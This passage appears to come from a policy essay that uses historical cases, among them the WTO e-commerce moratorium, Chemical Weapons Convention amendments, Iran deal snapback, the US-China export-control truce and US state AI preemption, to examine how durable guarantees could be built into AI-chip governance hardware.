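In 2022 a group that included India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block renewal of the WTO promise not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and gave way only in the last days of the conference. The resulting decision was the first to include a sunset clause, which would end the promise by 31 March 2024 unless members extended it. The draft text of the next renewal, the WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), is stricter. It ends the promise at the following ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever is earlier, and doesn't mention a further extension.

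That conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States wanted a permanent promise but would accept one lasting until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Turkey wanted the usual two years. The talks ended on 30 March without a deal, and the promise expired. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had accepted the 2030 date and only Brazil and Turkey blocked it. That is one side's account, but Jose also describes a dispute about length. The promise therefore ended even though both sides wanted to extend it.

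Members have since failed to revive it. Reuters' *19 members of the WTO, including US, agree among themselves* (2026) reported that in May Turkey dropped its opposition but Brazil did not, and that the United States and 18 other members promised not to tax one another's transmissions. Jose counted 23 members in the group later that month. A larger group of 67 has agreed on a way to apply a separate e-commerce agreement, which contains a similar promise with no planned end date. The WTO's General Council met again in October but took no decision on the lapsed promise, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) attributes the wider lack of progress at the WTO to governments' preoccupation with wars, energy prices and changing tariffs.

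Unanimity protects each member from harmful decisions, as Buchanan and Tullock argued, but WTO members needed consensus to keep the promise, so a single refusal could end it. If each of the 166 members independently had only a 0.1 percent chance of refusing a renewal, the renewal would still fail about 15 percent of the time. With three approvers, it would fail about 0.3 percent of the time. An AI agreement with few approvers would be much less fragile, but a wary party should still ask for a guarantee that continues until everyone agrees to end it.

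The promise may also have had less effect than its long duration suggests. Nobody could enforce it through the WTO's dispute system, and Jose thinks the practical difficulty of taxing data probably did more to prevent duties, so he does not expect countries to start charging them right away. Members also never agreed on what an "electronic transmission" was. Indonesia created a tariff category for some digital goods and argued that the promise covered only the act of transmission, which would let it tax the value of the content. Countries could similarly disagree about what a promise never to restrict "ordinary computing" covers.

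### Two tracks for changing the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, makes some changes much harder than others. Under Article XV, an amendment to the main text passes only if a majority of all parties vote for it at a special conference and none votes against it. It binds all parties, including those that abstained, once every state that voted for it has ratified it. Any party can therefore veto an amendment at the conference, but only by attending and voting no.

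Technical and administrative changes to the annexes follow an easier route:

1. A party proposes a change, and the head of the organization that administers the treaty evaluates it.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, recommends for or against it within 90 days.
3. If the Council is in favor and no party objects within another 90 days, the change passes.
4. If any party objects, all the parties decide at their next conference. They seek consensus first, but a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough.

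An objection on this track can delay a change but not block it. States also use the two-thirds rule to settle disputes about whether a proposal belongs on the easier track, so no single state can use the double veto that once troubled the UN Security Council.

The track had its most important test after March 2018, when someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The Convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its list of the most dangerous chemicals did not include Novichok agents. Adding them would require states to declare any production and accept inspections. The agents would also count toward the one tonne of listed chemicals that each state may hold for purposes such as medicine and research into protection.

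The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents in October 2018. The Executive Council recommended the change the following January, but an objection sent the decision to the full conference. Russia had meanwhile proposed its own additions. After Russia revised them, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020. These were the first additions to the Convention's list since the Convention took effect.

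If the change had required an amendment, Russia could have defeated it alone. Under the easier procedure, refusing might only have led to a vote that Russia would lose, so it had reason to negotiate over the contents of the list. That plausibly explains why the parties reached consensus, though Russia may also have wanted its own additions for other reasons. The change took effect about 20 months after it was proposed, which is quick for a treaty but slow compared with how often new generations of AI models appear.

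The drafters avoided much of the classification problem that makes update classes difficult. Any change to the annex that lists chemicals follows the easier track, however important the change is. Changes to some parts of the other annexes, including the rules for inspections that one party demands of another, can never follow that track. Officials can therefore often determine the procedure by checking which part of the text a proposal would alter, without judging its effects. A chip could use the same check if its designers kept the list of controlled jobs in one file and the basic permissions in another.

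In 1999 the parties also used the easier track to loosen a rule. States normally have to give 30 days' notice before transferring a listed chemical, which delayed shipments of tiny amounts of the toxin saxitoxin for medical tests. The parties removed the waiting period for such shipments of up to five milligrams.

The Convention lets police use some toxic chemicals. In 2021 the conference, using neither track, declared by 85 votes to 10 that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system was not a legitimate police use. Russia, whose forces had used such a chemical to end a theater siege in 2002, was among the opponents. Supporters regarded the decision as an interpretation of what the treaty already required. A state's veto over amendments would not have stopped the majority from narrowing one of its permissions in this way. On a chip, whoever defines the terms used in the rules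 would have the equivalent power, so a party that wants a veto over restrictions should also ask for one over definitions.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and in return the UN, the United States and the European Union lifted sanctions. The US administration also promised that, acting "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", it would "refrain from imposing new nuclear-related sanctions". The reference to Congress was a warning that the administration could not make the same promise on Congress's behalf.

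In March 2015, before the parties finished the nuclear deal, 47 Republican senators published a letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump did so in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. The United States then restored its old sanctions and added more. This was the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, and nothing in the deal could prevent it.

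The UN's promises had a stronger legal basis. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and set dates for ending the remaining UN restrictions, while the deal itself set dates for Iran's obligations:

| Provision | Planned term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UN arms embargo | 5 years | Ended in October 2020, returned in September 2025 |
| UN missile restrictions | 8 years | Ended in October 2023, returned in September 2025 |
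| Power to restore UN sanctions | 10 years | European states used it in August 2025 |
| Iran's limits on enriched uranium | 15 years | Iran began exceeding them in July 2019 |

The arms embargo on Iran showed how well an end date can protect the restricted party. In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend the embargo indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, and the embargo ended on schedule two months later. Extending the embargo required a new decision, so Iran's supporters did not have to win a vote to end it.

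Resolution 2231 also contained the opposite default, known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another participant was seriously failing to comply. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. Otherwise, the provisions of six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. The drafters chose this design because Russia or China might otherwise have vetoed a resolution restoring sanctions to protect Iran.

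The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's other 14 members objected, mainly because the United States had left the deal two years earlier and was no longer a participant. In September it announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost nobody else acted on this.

Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the limits, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. The three countries offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. It needed nine in favor, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for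 a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Resolution 2231, including the snapback power, was due to end on 18 October. Snapback took effect 30 days after notice, so the European states would have lost their chance if they had waited until late September. When a power is about to expire, its holders have a reason to use it while they can. Koremenos thinks limited terms help states renegotiate, but here the approaching deadline also made a confrontation more likely.

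On 18 October Iran, Russia and China declared that the resolution had ended and that the UN sanctions were not in force. Western governments treated the sanctions as valid and no longer due to expire. The automatic clause prevented Russia and China from blocking the sanctions' legal return, but it could not make them enforce them.

A flexHEG device could copy the procedure in Resolution 2231. A complaint from any approver would start a 30-day countdown, after which chips would return to an older, stricter ruleset unless the approvers signed an extension. A wary party might tolerate this because a complaint could bring back only rules the party had already read. Resolution 2231 similarly named the six earlier resolutions that could return. It also protected contracts companies had signed before the sanctions returned, as long as the work was consistent with the deal and with the Council's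 resolutions.

The failed American attempt shows a difficulty with putting such a clause on a chip. Other governments could decide that the United States had lost its right to complain, but a chip would check only whether the complaint carried a valid signature. If nobody had removed the American key from the chip's list after 2018, the chip would have started the countdown.

### The US-China truce on export controls

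In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. China responded in October with broad new controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, each government suspended its new measures for one year from 10 November.

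Under the truce, both governments suspended their rules but did not repeal them. Officials don't have to write or debate a suspended restriction again, and it returns on the set date if the parties do nothing. The truce therefore protected exporters only as long as both governments kept renewing it.

The suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and both sides extended them by only two months. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the extension on 23 September and left open whether a larger deal would follow. China confirmed its part on 9 November, the day before its pause would have ended. The commerce ministry's short statement gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

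The American rule was just as late. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) appeared in the government's official journal on 9 November, the last day of the old suspension. The bureau, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, did not have to consult the public first because export control law exempts such rules from that requirement. The exemption helped the bureau meet the deadline, but it would also let the bureau issue a new restriction just as quickly.

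China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That suspension now lasts until 27 January 2027, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) points out that a separate clause of the same notice, banning exports to American military users, stayed in force throughout. China's controls on 16 American companies and organizations also remain suspended for two more months, but exporters still need to apply for licenses to supply them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

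Both sides kept this promise for its full term and a little longer. The dates probably helped, because each government knew that the other's restrictions would return if its own did. But a company planning a factory needs to know the rules years ahead, and it now has to watch for a decision every two months.

The truce did not prevent a new restriction on AI chips. On 16 November 2026, a week after the extension, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

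The bureau presented the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips that existing controls already stopped them from buying, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures, Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The US suspension notice covers one named rule and contains no promise about others, so the two governments could disagree about whether the new rule broke the truce.

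The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They spoke warmly of their relationship, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

In an AI agreement, a promise to leave one rule alone gives little protection if the other side can achieve a similar result with a different rule. The two governments may also disagree about whether a change closes a loophole or adds a restriction, even when no software is involved. A promise about effects would be broader than a list of suspended rules. For example, it might guarantee that companies could continue to rent a certain amount of computing, but the parties would then have to agree on how to measure that amount.

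### The attempt to stop US states from regulating AI

AI companies in the United States have sought a similar guarantee against state rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems, with certain exceptions. The moratorium would have suspended many existing state laws and kept new ones from taking effect.

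Supporters argued that developers could not reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents, including many state officials of both parties, replied that Congress was removing state protections without offering any of its own. Senators tried to make the moratorium more acceptable by linking it to broadband funding, and two Republicans briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' rights. That compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

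The vote may overstate opposition to any limit on state rules, because some senators who favored a limit joined the majority once the moratorium was certain to fail. Still, supporters could not find a version that enough senators would accept. They tried again later that year through the annual defense bill, but that also failed.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order with part of the same aim. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, and any later president can revoke it. Later that month, New York's governor signed a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models.

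Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. A new moratorium would have to pass both Democratic-controlled houses, and Trump could veto a bill that revoked the executive order. AI companies therefore have a president who opposes many state rules, but no assurance that his policy will continue after he leaves office.

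An older moratorium did better. In 1998 Congress barred states from adding taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. That promise was much narrower than the AI moratorium, and states that already had such taxes could keep them for a long time. The short initial term also let Congress see the ban's effects before extending it. A limited promise about AI might have similar advantages, although states will probably find more reasons to regulate AI than they did to tax internet access.

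### Montana's right to compute and the limits on later legislatures

In April 2025, Montana limited its own power to regulate computing. Its Right to Compute Act protects people's ability to own and use computing resources "for lawful purposes". State and local governments may restrict this ability only when a restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act still regulates some uses of AI, requiring operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to develop a risk management policy.

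Of the laws discussed here, Montana's comes closest to permanently guaranteeing a minimum set of permissions. For example, a company could ask a court to strike down a local ban on large data centers, and the government would have to justify the ban. But the legislature can repeal the act by an ordinary majority, or pass a new restriction and state that the act does not apply to it.

In the United States and many other countries, an ordinary law cannot prevent a later legislature from changing it. The US Supreme Court stated the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), writing that one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". The principle protects democracy, because if this year's majority could fix the law forever, voters could elect new representatives but not change the policy. A right-to-compute act is therefore not a foreclosure guarantee, though it may still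 influence judges and make legislators more cautious.

In *Fletcher v. Peck*, the Supreme Court also recognized an exception. Georgia's legislature had sold a vast area of land after speculators bribed most of its members, and the next legislature canceled the sale. The Court ruled that the cancellation could not take the land from later buyers who had paid in good faith, because the original grant was a contract and the US Constitution bars states from undermining contracts. Later decisions narrowed the exception. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Court let Mississippi shut down a lottery company 13 years after granting it a 25-year charter, because a state cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. A court might treat a promise never to restrict dangerous AI the same way.

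A government can sometimes make itself liable for damages if it later changes the rules. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and some of the banks failed or nearly failed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The contracts left Congress free to add the restriction but made doing so expensive, which in Patell and Guest's terms is a way of tying hands. A chip exporter's government could similarly promise to compensate buyers if it later tightened the restrictions in their chips' firmware, but the payment would have to be large enough to matter to a government worried about national security.

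Constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, where repealing it would require another amendment. However, neither a state law nor a state constitution can bind the federal government. If Congress required location checks on every AI chip, a chip owner in Montana would have to comply.

A treaty would not fully solve this problem either. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides a conflicting earlier treaty. The United States would still be violating international law, and the other parties could retaliate, but American officials would follow the new act. A Chinese negotiator who wanted a guarantee that could survive a change of Congress would have to rely on the threat of retaliation or on hardware that Congress could not alter after delivery.

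### How far the comparison goes

These five cases are not a fair sample, because they are prominent and recent and each involved a dispute. Promises that nobody challenges attract much less attention, so the cases cannot show how often such promises fail. The stakes also differ greatly. A tax on downloads would raise prices, while a mistaken guarantee about AI could allow a catastrophe, and governments may be more willing to break a promise when the danger is greater.

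A government could always ignore one of these promises and accept the consequences, as the United States did when it left the Iran deal, because no hardware enforced them. If the same promise were part of a chip's permanent code, a new president could not withdraw it from chips already in other countries, but could still stop sales of new chips or punish owners for using the old ones.

Hardware would also remove some helpful flexibility. The WTO's promise lapsed in 1999, and members renewed it retroactively two years later with no obvious harm. When the US-China suspensions were about to end, officials could announce an extension weeks before publishing the legal text. A chip with firmware set to expire would lock or change its rules on schedule, even if the governments had already agreed to renew but had not yet signed.
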